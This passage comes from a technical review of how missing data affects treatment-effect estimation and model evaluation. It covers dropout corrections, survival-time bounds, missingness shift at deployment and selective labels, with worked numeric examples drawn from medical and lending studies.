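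Complete-case analysis did almost as well once most treatments were recorded, because its biased estimates still put people in roughly the right order. When recording depended only on the inputs, most methods performed similarly. MTRNet was designed for this situation but did worse on the class-size data. Sundberg and colleagues suggest that the dataset, with about 7,000 pupils, was too small and varied for a neural network.

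### How dropout in one group creates false differences

Outcomes are often missing because people leave a study or move away. If dropout depends only on the inputs and the treatment, the people who remain are still comparable to those who left with the same inputs and treatment. Analysing only the people with recorded outcomes (complete-case analysis) is then correct given unlimited data. Pryce, Diaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2025) show in *Causal Machine Learning for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that it can still mislead in samples of realistic size.

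Suppose a treatment lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points for everyone, from 10% to 5% for younger patients and from 30% to 25% for older ones. Of 200 older patients who got the treatment, only 20 stay in the study, and 5 of them die. Machine-learning models reduce the influence of chance in small groups by pulling their estimates towards those for similar people. A model might therefore put the risk for older treated patients at 15%, halfway between the 25% observed in that group and the 5% for younger treated patients. Few untreated patients dropped out, so the model estimates their risk correctly. It then estimates that the treatment lowers the risk by 5 points for younger patients and 15 for older ones, and doctors would wrongly conclude that older patients benefit three times as much.

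Imputing the missing outcomes with the same model would not help. It would assign a 15% risk to each of the 180 older patients who left, and the false difference would remain in a dataset that now looked complete.

The alternative is to weight each remaining patient by 1 divided by the probability of staying, so each of the 20 older patients counts ten times. This gives the right answer on average if the weights are correct, but one more death among the 20 would raise the estimated risk by 5 points.

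Pryce's team combine the two approaches in the mDR-learner, which extends the doubly robust correction from runtime confounding. It starts with the model's predictions and adds the weighted errors observed among people who stayed:

Corrected effect = μ̂₁ − μ̂₀ + [T/ê − (1 − T)/(1 − ê)] × (C/Ĝ) × (Y − μ̂)

Here μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, and μ̂ is the prediction for the treatment the person received. ê is the propensity score, C is 1 if the outcome is known and 0 if not, and Ĝ is the estimated probability that it is known. A final model predicts the corrected effect from the inputs.

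In the example, the death rate among the 20 older treated patients who stayed is 10 percentage points higher than predicted. One in ten stayed and each is weighted by ten, so the average correction is 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 10 points. This raises the estimated risk for older treated patients from 15% to 25% and removes the false difference. But the estimate is still based on 20 people, so its margin of error is about 19 points either way.

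Large weights can make the mDR-learner unstable. A second method, the mEP-learner, adjusts the predicted outcomes until the weighted errors average to zero, so people with extreme weights have less influence.

In simulations with 400 to 3,200 people, both methods outperformed their complete-case versions in all three scenarios. They also outperformed the versions that used imputed outcomes in the two scenarios where the true effect varied in a complicated way. Imputation did well in the scenario where the effect varied simply.

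The researchers then applied the methods to a German breast cancer trial of hormonal therapy, in which 224 of the 686 patients left within three years. Patients who stayed had higher levels of the progesterone receptor, a protein linked to greater benefit from the therapy, and the difference was larger in the hormonal group. The new methods estimated smaller benefits than complete-case analysis, as the researchers had expected, while imputation raised the estimates. Nobody knows the true effects for these patients, so the trial cannot show which method was right. In the simulations, the confidence intervals for individual patients were very wide for some people and usually missed the true effect for others.

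### When patients leave because they are dying

All of these corrections fail if dropout depends on the outcome itself. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (Wang, Frauen et al., 2025) studies this problem in cancer research, where dropout from colorectal cancer studies has reached 53%. Patients who are close to death may move to palliative care and stop attending appointments. Their survival times are censored, meaning the records show only that they were alive when they left. Since nobody observes how long these patients lived, researchers could not determine the CATE even with unlimited data.

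Wang and colleagues instead calculate a range for average survival under each treatment. The low end is the average if everyone who left died immediately. The high end is the average if those who left lived for γ longer on average, where γ is an assumed maximum. If ξ is the share of people who leave, the range is γ × ξ wide.

Suppose treated patients are observed for an average of 12 months before they die or leave, and 30% of them leave. For untreated patients, the figures are 10 months and 20%.

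| Assumed maximum survival after leaving | Average survival if treated | Average survival if untreated | Effect of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 12 to 13.5 months | 10 to 11 months | +1 to +3.5 months |
| 12 months | 12 to 15.6 months | 10 to 12.4 months | −0.4 to +5.6 months |

If patients live at most 5 months on average after dropping out, the treatment prolongs life no matter how dropout is related to survival. If that maximum is 12 months, the records are not enough to determine whether the treatment prolongs life.

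This is a sensitivity analysis like the one for hidden confounding, but γ is easier to choose than Λ because doctors know roughly how long such patients live. Wang's team cite lung cancer trials in which patients typically survived no more than two to five months after dropping out. They provide a doubly robust method for estimating the ranges. In simulations, inserting the fitted models directly into the formulas gave errors 1.43 times as large as that method's.

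### Why individual effects can be easier to recover than the average

Zuo and colleagues prove that when values are missing not at random, an analyst can sometimes calculate the CATE exactly, rather than only as a range, even when the average effect for the whole population cannot be calculated. The CATE depends only on P(Y|X, T), how the outcome varies with the inputs and the treatment, whereas the average effect also depends on how common each kind of person is.

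In one example, a treatment raises the chance of a good outcome by 60 percentage points in group A and lowers it by 60 in group B. Everyone's outcome is recorded, but group and treatment are both missing for 49% of people. The records are equally consistent with a quarter of people belonging to group B, which makes the average effect +30 points, and with half belonging to it, which makes the average effect zero. The effects within each group are the same in both cases.

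The result assumes that the complete inputs include every confounder, and that the outcome does not influence whether the inputs and treatment are recorded. The second assumption would fail if the employment office kept better files on people who found work. The assumptions do allow gaps in inputs and treatments to depend on the missing values themselves. For example, people with an arrest record may be less willing to report it.

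The remaining restriction concerns gaps in the outcome. If these could depend on the inputs, the treatment and the outcome all at once, the same records would fit different CATEs. In another of the researchers' examples, the effects in two groups could be 40 and 30 points, or 20 and 10. An analyst therefore has to rule out one of the three dependences:

| Whether the outcome is recorded does not depend on | It may depend on | What else is needed |
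|---|---|---|
| The outcome itself | Inputs and treatment | Nothing; complete records are enough |
| The treatment | Inputs and outcome | The treatment affects the outcome and has at least as many levels as the outcome |
| The inputs, or one chosen input | Treatment, outcome and any other inputs | The input is related to the outcome and has at least as many levels |

Each exclusion applies among people who are alike in the other respects. For the second case, suppose we know whether each jobseeker attended the course, but some do not answer a survey about whether they found work. Whether or not they took the course, 80% of those who found work answer, compared with 40% of those who did not find work.

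| Per 100 people | Report having work | Report having none | Do not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the course | 16 | 32 | 52 |
| Did not | 8 | 36 | 56 |

The answers alone suggest employment rates of 33% and 18%, an effect of 15 points. The true effect is 10. To correct this, let a be the number of people with work who did not answer for each one who did, and let b be the same ratio for people without work. Since both ratios are the same whether or not people took the course:

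16a + 32b = 52

8a + 36b = 56

The solution is a = 0.25 and b = 1.5. So 20 of the 100 course-takers (16 × 1.25) and 10 of the others (8 × 1.25) found work, which gives the correct effect. If the course had no effect, the two equations would be identical and could not be solved for a and b. But the two groups' answers would also be identical, which would show that the effect is zero.

With a yes-or-no treatment and a continuous outcome such as earnings, there are more unknowns than equations. The analyst must therefore assume a mathematical form for the outcome and for the chance that a person answers, and the result depends on the forms chosen.

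Zuo's team tested several methods on simulated data in which about 20% of inputs, treatments and outcomes were missing. Complete-case analysis was nearly unbiased when the outcome did not affect whether it was recorded, but could be badly biased when it did. In every case, multiple imputation was noticeably biased in some settings.

*Comparing Missing Data Methods for Estimating Average Treatment Effects Under Time-Varying Confounding* (Swallow, Brestrich and Velasco-Pardo, 2026) seems to conflict with this, because it found multiple imputation fairly robust even when treatments or outcomes were missing not at random. But it studied average effects, and compared multiple imputation only with complete-case analysis and two simpler kinds of imputation. All four methods were more biased when values were missing not at random, so multiple imputation was the best of the four but still not correct.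 Values missing not at random also reduced overlap, with nearly 24% of the estimated propensity scores below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with well under 5% for other kinds of missing data.

Zuo and colleagues applied their methods to 8,707 applicants to Job Corps, an American training programme, to estimate how much gaining a qualification raised later earnings. About 21% had no record of whether they gained one, and 21% had no recorded earnings. For the most common type of applicant, every method found a positive effect. The methods assume that certain variables do not affect whether people report their earnings. The effect stayed positive when the researchers relaxed each of these assumptions in turn, letting the variable change the odds of reporting by a factor of up to 7.4. This is good evidence that missing earnings do not explain the result for that type of applicant. However, people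 who gained a qualification may have been more motivated to begin with, and the analysis did not test for such hidden confounding.

A model built this way estimates treatment effects for people whose inputs are all known. If a new patient has no test result, the hospital must average the effects over the possible results, which again requires knowing how common each result is among untested patients. Mayer and colleagues' approach does estimate the effect for such a patient, but it is valid at another hospital only if tests are missing there for the same reasons.

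The table lists what each method requires. All of them also need the usual overlap condition, and all except the first assume that the complete inputs include every confounder.

| What is missing | Assumption about the gaps | Usable estimator | What happens if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that the decision-maker also lacked | Treatment was as good as random given the recorded values and the missingness pattern | Doubly robust forests that can split on missing values | A value that the doctor saw but did not record acts as an unobserved confounder |
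| Inputs, some of them missing because of the treatment | The analyst knows which gaps the treatment caused and can impute them without leaving traces of the treatment | Selective imputation | Bias that can reverse the sign of the effect |
| Treatments | Recording depends only on the inputs | Complete cases or MTRNet | Bias that more data does not remove |
| Treatments | Recording depends only on the inputs and the outcome | The doubly robust learner of Sundberg and colleagues | Bias, for example if treated people are more likely to have a record |
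| Outcomes | Dropout depends only on the inputs and the treatment | mDR-learner or mEP-learner | Bias, because people who left differ from similar people who stayed |
| Survival times, with dropout that depends on survival | A maximum for average survival after leaving | The range calculated by Wang and colleagues | The true effect may lie outside the range |
| Inputs, treatments and outcomes, not at random | The outcome does not affect gaps in the other two, and one dependence is absent from gaps in the outcome | Complete cases if the outcome does not affect its own recording; otherwise a joint model of the outcome and its recording | The records fit several different CATEs, and the estimate may be wrong |

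## What happens when the pattern of missing data changes after deployment?

A model trained on incomplete records learns what a missing value indicated about a person when staff made those records. A later change in which values go unrecorded, called a missingness shift, causes errors because what the model learned no longer holds.

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19. Public health data put the region's true vaccination rate between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated at places such as pharmacies or stadiums, and the provider was never informed. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly.

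Payments and policies also affect what staff record. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, cite evidence that financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new diagnoses. Software can also change the inputs, for example when a company revises the table that converts payment codes into payment types. Some data, such as the medication histories in the Michigan infection model, arrive too late for live use.

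Developers can also cause a missingness shift by filling gaps in the training data with measurements that will not be available when the model is used. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026) warn in *Prediction with Missing Data* that a shift is especially likely in this case.

### When software stores a blank as "no"

Suppose half of all patients have a condition, and the risk of a bad outcome is 50% with it and 10% without it. The source hospital records every case, but the target hospital records only half of them, and its software shows "no" for everyone else.

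Of 100 patients at the target, 25 have a "yes" on record. The other 75 have a "no", but 25 of them have the condition. The average risk among those 75 is (25 × 50% + 50 × 10%) / 75 = 23.3%.

| Record | Share of source | Share of target | Risk in source | Risk in target | Model's prediction in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| No | 50% | 75% | 10% | 23.3% | 10% |
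| Everyone | | | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The patients at the two hospitals are equally ill, but the model predicts an average risk of 20% at the target hospital instead of 30%. An analyst who compared only the inputs would see fewer cases there and might think the lower prediction was right.

If recording improves, the model overestimates risk instead of underestimating it. A model trained at the target hospital would learn a 23.3% risk for patients with a "no". If the hospital then began to record every case, the true risk for those patients would fall to 10%.

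Real records can miss more than half of cases. In *Comparison and bias analysis of medically attended acute gastroenteritis incidence estimates*, diagnosis codes picked up only 36% of the cases that patients reported in a survey, although patients' memories are also unreliable.

The problem is much easier to handle if the software marks blanks as "unknown". Suppose entries are blank purely by chance. The risk is then 50% for "yes", 10% for "no" and 30% for "unknown", however many entries are blank. A change in the number of blanks changes only the mix of records, so it is a covariate shift. Zhou and colleagues prove that it is also a covariate shift when the gaps depend only on variables that are always recorded, such as age.

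The source data must still contain some unknown entries, or the model cannot learn the risk associated with them. The source data in the example contain none, so the developer would have to blank some entries at random before training.

### How badly can the source model do?

If the data doesn't mark which values are missing, the best model for the source can be useless at the target. Suppose doctors and nurses each have a field for recording whether a patient smokes. At the source, the nurses' field is nearly always filled in and the doctors' field rarely is, while the opposite is true at the target. A linear model trained at the source puts nearly all its weight on the nurses' field, which is almost always empty at the target. Zhou and colleagues show that, in the limit, this model does no better than predicting the average outcome for everyone.

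It can also do far worse than that. In another of the paper's examples, two inputs have opposing effects. To illustrate with made-up numbers, let the outcome be 3A + B plus noise, and let B be −3A plus separate noise, where A and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The effects of A and B largely cancel, so the outcome has a variance of only 2, which is also the average squared error of always predicting the mean.

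If nobody at the target records A and the software fills in zero, the source model's prediction equals B. Its average squared error is then 10, five times the error from always predicting the mean. A model retrained without A would give B a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, and its average squared error would be 1.9.

An input available in training can be missing entirely after deployment. Kirchmeyer, Gallinari and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation with non-stochastic missing data*, give the example of an online advertising company that has data on returning visitors' past use of a shop's site but no such data for first-time visitors. Their model learns from returning visitors to generate a substitute for the missing information. This works only if the missing information is related to the available inputs in the same way for both groups.

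### Adjusting the model without new outcomes

A hospital that wants to correct for under-recording cannot estimate what share of cases it misses from its records alone. If 25% of patients have a "yes" in their records, it may be that 25% have the condition and staff record every case, or that 50% have it and staff record half.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the hospital needs only the ratio between the two recording rates. Let mₛ and mₜ be the probabilities that a true value goes unrecorded in the source and in the target. If the patients are alike, then:

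(1 − mₜ) / (1 − mₛ) = share with a recorded value in target / share with a recorded value in source

In the example this is 25% / 50% = 0.5. Here a "recorded value" means anything other than zero or "no".

The hospital can now work out the correct predictions at the target without knowing any outcomes there. Let a be the predicted risk for a "no" and b the extra risk for a "yes". The average risk is still 30%, because the patients are alike. At the source, 25% of all patients have both a "yes" and the bad outcome. At the target, staff record half as many cases, so the figure is 12.5%. This gives two equations:

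a + 0.25b = 0.30

0.25(a + b) = 0.125

The solution is a = 23.3% and a + b = 50%, which matches the true risks. For a linear model with many inputs, the general formula is:

βₜ = E[XₜᵀXₜ]⁻¹ (ratio ⊙ E[XₛᵀY])

βₜ contains the weights for the target. E[XₜᵀXₜ] describes how the inputs vary together in the target, and E[XₛᵀY] describes how each input varies with the outcome in the source. The symbol ⊙ means that each input's entry is multiplied by its own ratio.

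For other kinds of model, if the target records every input less completely than the source, the developer can delete source entries at random until the recording rates match, then retrain. In the example, this means changing half of the "yes" entries to "no". If the target records some inputs more completely, deletion cannot fully reproduce the target's records, because the source lacks the extra values.

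Zhou and colleagues tested the linear adjustment on artificial data and on three public datasets with artificial outcomes. They removed values at random, at different rates in source and target. In the table, a model with an error of 1 does no better than predicting the mean.

| Data | Source model | Adjusted model | Model trained on the target's outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one input | 1.259 | 0.186 | 0.178 |
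| Two opposing inputs | 1.103 | 0.209 | 0.206 |
| Census | 0.380 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Bank | 0.480 | 0.442 | 0.433 |
| Thyroid | 0.320 | 0.291 | 0.251 |

The adjustment helped every time, but only slightly on the three public datasets. A more flexible model sometimes needed no adjustment. With two copies of one input, boosted decision trees trained only on the source had an error of 0.166, as low as if trained on the target, because they could use whichever copy was present. But with two opposing inputs, their error was 0.475, more than twice that of the adjusted linear model.

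The adjustment made predictions worse on real hospital data. The researchers used data from about 3,000 intensive care patients at each of two US hospitals to predict who would die within 48 hours. When they moved a model from the second hospital to the first, adjusting it lowered the AUROC from 0.593 to 0.540 and roughly tripled the squared error. The results were similar when they moved a model from the first hospital to the second.

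Zhou and colleagues point out that the two hospitals probably had different kinds of patients, and that doctors may choose tests according to how a patient is doing. Either would violate the method's assumptions. They suggest using the method when an institution suddenly changes its paperwork but its patients stay much the same.

### Should a model use the gaps as inputs?

When gaps in the data depend on a patient's condition, a model can use them to make predictions. Catoire and colleagues give the example of predicting severe brain injury from whether a patient takes blood thinners. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to say what medicines they take, so an injury is more likely when the answer is missing.

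Suppose that 20 of 100 patients have a severe brain injury, and that staff fail to record medicines for 16 of those 20 and for 8 of the other 80. The risk of injury is then 16/24 = 67% without a medication record and 4/76 = 5% with one. If the hospital later obtains medication lists from pharmacies, and chance alone determines which lists are missing, the risk becomes 20% in both groups (assuming the medicines themselves are unrelated to injury). A model that had learned to predict injury from missing records would still predict 67% and 5%, which is far off for both groups. Marking the blanks as "unknown" does not help here, because the original gaps depended on the outcome.

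A model that ignored the gaps would predict 20% for everyone, which is correct on average both before and after the change but useless for finding injured patients before it. Catoire and colleagues describe this trade-off. Using the gaps makes predictions more accurate as long as recording habits stay the same. Predictions that ignore the gaps can remain valid if those habits change, but they are harder to get right because the developer must know how the outcome relates to values that nobody recorded.

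A model can still depend on which entries are missing even if the developer leaves out the missingness indicators. If the developer fills every gap with the same value, such as the average, a flexible model can learn to use that value as a sign that the entry was missing.

Agniel and colleagues measured how much information test orders contain, using records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. They examined 272 kinds of laboratory test and predicted which patients would be alive about three years later. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival, even after adjustment for age, sex and race. Adding the result or the timing of the order improved predictions based on age, sex and race for 174 tests, and in 118 of these the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

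The earlier example of white blood cell counts at unusual hours comes from this study. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order this test in the middle of the night unless a patient seems ill. By contrast, patients who had cholesterol tests, which are typical of routine check-ups, were more likely to survive.

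The amount of data in a record is also related to how sick the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that severely ill patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy ones. A developer who trains only on patients with plenty of data will therefore have an unusually sick training group.

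Because these patterns depend on local habits, Agniel and colleagues warn that a survival model built on their data might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied, and that such models need updating as practice changes. They deliberately used simple models with one kind of test at a time, so their results do not show how much the timing of tests would add to a model with a patient's full history.

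Many developers leave out recording patterns, hoping their models will transfer better. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* tested this on 31,692 intensive care patients at one Boston hospital. Patients who arrived at weekends and did well had fewer tests than similar weekday patients. The researchers trained one model on weekday patients and another on weekend patients, then compared the two on the same weekend patients. They used the C-index, which is similar to AUROC but measures how well a model ranks survival times.

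The average difference between the weekday and weekend models was 0.016 for a neural network that ignored which tests doctors had ordered and when, and 0.011 for a network that used this information. It was also 0.011 for a third network, which also learned to predict the next tests. Ignoring this information therefore did not help, but the differences are about as small as the uncertainty in each estimate (a standard deviation of roughly 0.01). Moving from weekdays to weekends within one hospital is also a milder change than a new testing policy or a move to another country.

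### Did the people change, or only the data?

The linear adjustment treats every fall in recorded cases as a recording problem. If the condition had become half as common and staff still recorded every case, 25% of patients would again have a "yes", but the risk for a "no" would remain 10%. The original model would still be correct, and the adjustment would wrongly raise the prediction for a "no" to 23.3%.

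*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* illustrates the same ambiguity with a model that predicts which users will cancel a music-streaming subscription. Recorded listening may fall because users are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It may also fall because the software failed to match some users to their listening history and filled in zeros, which doesn't change their chance of cancelling.

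The researchers simulated both causes and tried to estimate the model's current F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of cases caught. Reweighting old records to match the new inputs assumes the population changed. Optimal transport, which matches new records to old ones and carries over the old outcomes, assumes only the data changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

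| What really changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening histories failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when its assumption was true. When both causes were present, assuming that nothing had changed gave the best estimate of the three.

The researchers' own method uses information that data systems often log anyway, such as whether a match succeeded or how old a stored value is. It has three steps:

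1. Take older records with known outcomes and reproduce the fault in them. If age is now missing for 60% of users, blank it for 60% of the old records and fill the gaps the same way the live system does.
2. Reweight the old records so that they match current users on inputs that the fault did not affect, such as country.
3. Run the model on these records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

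The result is an estimate of how well the model performs now. Repeating the test with one fault repaired shows how much that repair would help.

They tried this on twelve benchmark tasks and several datasets that span longer periods. The populations in these datasets really differed, but the researchers added the faults themselves. When the fault was missing values, the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, were:

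| Method | Twelve benchmark tasks | Subscriptions | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Reweight on all inputs | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Reproduce the fault only | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Reproduce the fault and reweight on unaffected inputs | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

The combined method usually did best, but for the F1 score on loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change was slightly more accurate.

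In a twelve-week simulation of the subscription model with five faults, the size of a fault was a poor predictor of how much repairing it would help. In week 6, user profiles failed to match for many people, but repairing this would have gained little. Correcting the payment codes would have helped most. In week 9, correcting the currency units would have helped most, but a test that ignored changes in the population suggested it would make the model slightly worse.

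The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The cause is unknown, but reweighting cannot reproduce an outcome shift.

The main experiments also removed values at random and assumed that engineers had identified every fault. A new hospital policy on whom to test would leave gaps for particular kinds of patients, so blanking old records at random would reproduce the right number of gaps but put them in the wrong patients' records.

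## How can performance in a new setting be estimated before deployment?

Developers can estimate a model's error in a new setting without outcome data from it if the recorded inputs account for both which people in the original setting have known outcomes and how the new setting differs from the original one. If something unrecorded also matters, they can calculate only a range of possible errors. They can also calculate how badly the model would perform under the worst of a set of plausible changes.

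### Selective labels

A bank sees the outcome, or label, of a loan only for applicants it approved, and a hospital knows whether a patient's troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) was high only if a doctor ordered the test. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that never come about. Every patient has a troponin level even if nobody measures it, but rejected applicants have no loan to repay, so a label for them could only mean whether they would have repaid if the bank had approved them.

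Developers who test a model on labelled cases measure its error on people who were selected, such as applicants a bank approved or patients a doctor chose to test. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) sorts the ways cases are selected into the three classes used for missing data: completely at random, at random and not at random.

In the earlier young-and-old example, the source population was 80% young, and the model's error rate there was 10% for young people and 30% for old people. Suppose only 90% of the young people and 30% of the old people in the source have labels. Out of 1,000 people, the labelled sample then contains 720 young people with 72 errors and 60 old people with 18 errors. Its error rate is 90/780, or about 11.5%.

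The target population is half young and half old, so the true error there is 0.20 (assuming, unlike before, that the error rate at each age stays the same). To get from 0.115 to 0.20, an analyst has to correct for both the missing labels and the different mix of ages. Each correction gives the labelled people different weights:

| Correction | Weight of a labelled young person | Weight of a labelled old person | Estimated error |
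|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.115 |
| Selective labels only | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 1/0.3 = 3.33 | 0.14 |
| Covariate shift only | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.625/0.9 = 0.69 | 2.5/0.3 = 8.33 | 0.20 |

Correcting only for selective labels gives the error in the whole source population, while correcting only for covariate shift treats the labelled people as typical of that population. Both problems make the model look better than it is here, because old people are rare in the source and even rarer among the labelled people. If the source had labelled mostly old people, the two effects could have partly cancelled out.

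The full correction is less precise because it depends heavily on 60 old people. Its 95% margin of error is about 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the uncorrected estimate. The uncorrected estimate therefore looks more reliable, even though its interval excludes the true error.

### What the correction assumes

Ulichney and Coston prove that this double correction gives the target risk under four assumptions:

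- Among source people with the same recorded inputs, whether someone has a label is unrelated to the outcome.
- The outcome depends on the inputs in the same way in the source and the target, so any shift is a covariate shift.
- Every kind of person in the source had some chance of getting a label.
- No kind of person is vastly more common in the target than in the source.

Let L be the model's loss on one person and μ(x) its average loss on labelled source people with inputs x. D is 1 if a source person has a label and 0 if not, and π(x) is the probability of having one. As before, p(x) and q(x) are the shares of the source and the target with inputs x. The target risk is then:

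Target risk = Σ q(x) μ(x) = E_source[ q(X)/p(X) × D/π(X) × L ]

The first form averages the loss for each kind of person, weighted by how common that kind is in the target. The second form uses the weights in the last row of the table. Neither form requires outcomes from the target.

In practice, analysts have to estimate μ, π and the ratio q/p, and any mistake carries over into the result. Ulichney and Coston therefore combine the two forms in a doubly robust estimator, like the one for runtime confounding:

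Estimate = target average of μ̂(X) + source average of [ q̂(X)/p̂(X) × D/π̂(X) × (L − μ̂(X)) ]

Suppose the fitted model predicts a 20% error rate for old people when the actual rate is 30%. The first term is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. Labelled old people make up 6% of the source and each have a weight of 8.33, and their error rate is 10 points higher than predicted. The second term is therefore 0.06 × 8.33 × 0.10 = 0.05, which brings the estimate back to 0.20.

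The correction is complete here because both parts of the weight are right. If the analyst also put the labelling rate for old people at 40% instead of 30%, the estimate would be 0.19.

### Tests on intensive care records

Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 US intensive care admissions. They trained a model at one hospital whose patients were typical of the database, then estimated its error at three others. The first had younger patients and more African American patients, the second had more white patients, and the third had older patients and more patients whose ethnicity was listed as unknown or "other".

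The researchers used real patient inputs but simulated the outcomes so they would know the true error. They also simulated the labels, which covered about 30% of source patients and became scarcer among the oldest as selection grew stronger. The new estimator had the least bias at all three target hospitals. Correcting for covariate shift alone overstated the error everywhere, and more so as selection grew stronger. Correcting for selective labels alone worked only when source and target were the same hospital. Weighting for both problems without the doubly robust step also gave biased estimates.

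The advantage was smaller when measured by total error, which includes random variation as well as bias. One of the simpler methods did about as well at each of two hospitals, and at the third the results were too uncertain to rank the methods. The researchers ran only 20 simulations at each strength of selection.

They then used real outcomes from four laboratory tests, including troponin, which doctors had ordered for only some patients. For BNP, a marker of strain on the heart, the new method's error estimate at two of the target hospitals was much larger than both the uncorrected estimate and the one corrected only for selective labels. Nobody knows which estimate was right, because the untested patients have no results. The first assumption is also doubtful here. The inputs were demographics, admission details and the type of unit, but a doctor probably orders a troponin test because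 of symptoms that these inputs leave out.

### When the assumptions fail

In the age example, suppose doctors avoided testing the frailest old people, and the model's error rate is 50% for old people without labels and 30% for those with labels. The true rate for all old people is then 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 50% = 44%. This makes the error rate in the target 27%, but the estimator would still give 20%.

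The estimate would also be 0.20 if labelling depended only on age but the error rate for old people rose to 40% in the target. The true error would then be 0.25, as in the earlier example of decomposing a loss, and the estimate would miss the whole outcome term.

When Ulichney and Coston simulated these two failures, every method became more biased as the violation grew. Their estimator and simple weighting for both problems did best under mild to moderate hidden selection and under outcome shift, but strong hidden selection eventually undermined all the methods. Their estimator was less affected when part of the source had no labels, or when the target contained more people of a kind rare in the source. The serious risks therefore come from violations of the first two assumptions, which are also the two that analysts cannot test with the data they have before deployment.

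Hidden selection can even reverse a model's ranking. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models for detecting blocked heart arteries from electrocardiograms (ECGs). Some dangerous blockages don't show up on an ECG, and doctors find them only because symptoms or blood tests lead them to investigate further.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG, and 100 of them have a blockage that the ECG doesn't show. Doctors test 90 of those 100 because of their symptoms, and 45 of the other 900. Another 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG, and 300 of them have a blockage. Doctors test 90% of both the patients with a blockage and those without.

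| ECG | Patients tested | Blockages among tested | Blockages among untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 135 | 67% | 1% |
| Abnormal | 900 | 30% | 30% |

A model trained on the tested patients would correctly learn that a normal ECG is associated with higher risk in that group. It would perform well on held-out tested patients but rank everyone else's risk in the wrong order.

Schubert and colleagues found signs of this in an American emergency department. They trained three models to predict who would need a stent or bypass, using data from patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors examine the arteries directly. Among such patients, the models' AUROC was between 0.740 and 0.770. In 65,854 visits without catheterisation or a stress test, their AUROC for major cardiac events within 30 days was between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than chance. The two ranges are for different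 outcomes, so hidden selection may not explain the whole gap.

Better evidence comes from models trained at a Chinese hospital to detect particular conditions and then applied to the same untested American patients. Models for three types of heart attack had AUROCs from 0.680 to 0.709. A model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUROC of 0.310. Among the tenth of patients with the lowest scores from this model, 34.3% had a major cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores.

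In simulations, weighting patients by their chance of being tested did not prevent the reversal when the researchers calculated that chance from the model's inputs alone. The weighting worked when they also used the clinical information that had prompted the tests. An evaluator should therefore include everything known to have influenced testing, even variables that the model does not use.

### Bounds when selection is partly hidden

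If some of that information was never recorded, an analyst can instead assume a limit on how much labelled and unlabelled people differ. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, start from this equation:

Risk(x) = r(x) + [1 − π(x)] × δ(x)

Here r(x) is the risk among labelled people with inputs x, and δ(x) is the risk among similar unlabelled people minus r(x). The records show r and π but not δ.

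Suppose a bank approved 40% of a group of similar applicants, and 5% of those defaulted. If the rejected applicants would have defaulted at least as often as the approved ones but no more than twice as often, their risk is between 5% and 10%. The risk for the whole group is then between 5% and 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 10% = 8%. Without this assumption, the group's risk could be anywhere from 2% to 62%.

Limits on risk also give limits on performance. If the model predicts 5% for this group, its average squared loss is 0.0475 if the true risk is 5% and 0.0745 if it is 8%. To find the worst-case average loss across all applicants, the analyst takes the highest loss that the limits allow in each group and averages them. The share of defaulters that a model catches also depends on the total number of defaulters, which is unknown, so Rambachan and colleagues search for the worst combination of risks across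 all groups.

This limit applies to outcomes, whereas sensitivity models for treatment effects usually limit the odds of treatment. Rambachan and colleagues consider outcomes easier to reason about when judges, doctors or managers made the past decisions. A bank may also have evidence about the limit, such as whether rejected applicants defaulted on a credit card.

Random assignment of cases to decision-makers can provide a limit too. Suppose a bank assigns applications to loan officers at random, and the most lenient officer approves 90% of them. If 5% of all the applications this officer handles end in default, the default rate if every application were approved would be between 5% and 15%, because anywhere from none to all of the rejected 10% could have defaulted.

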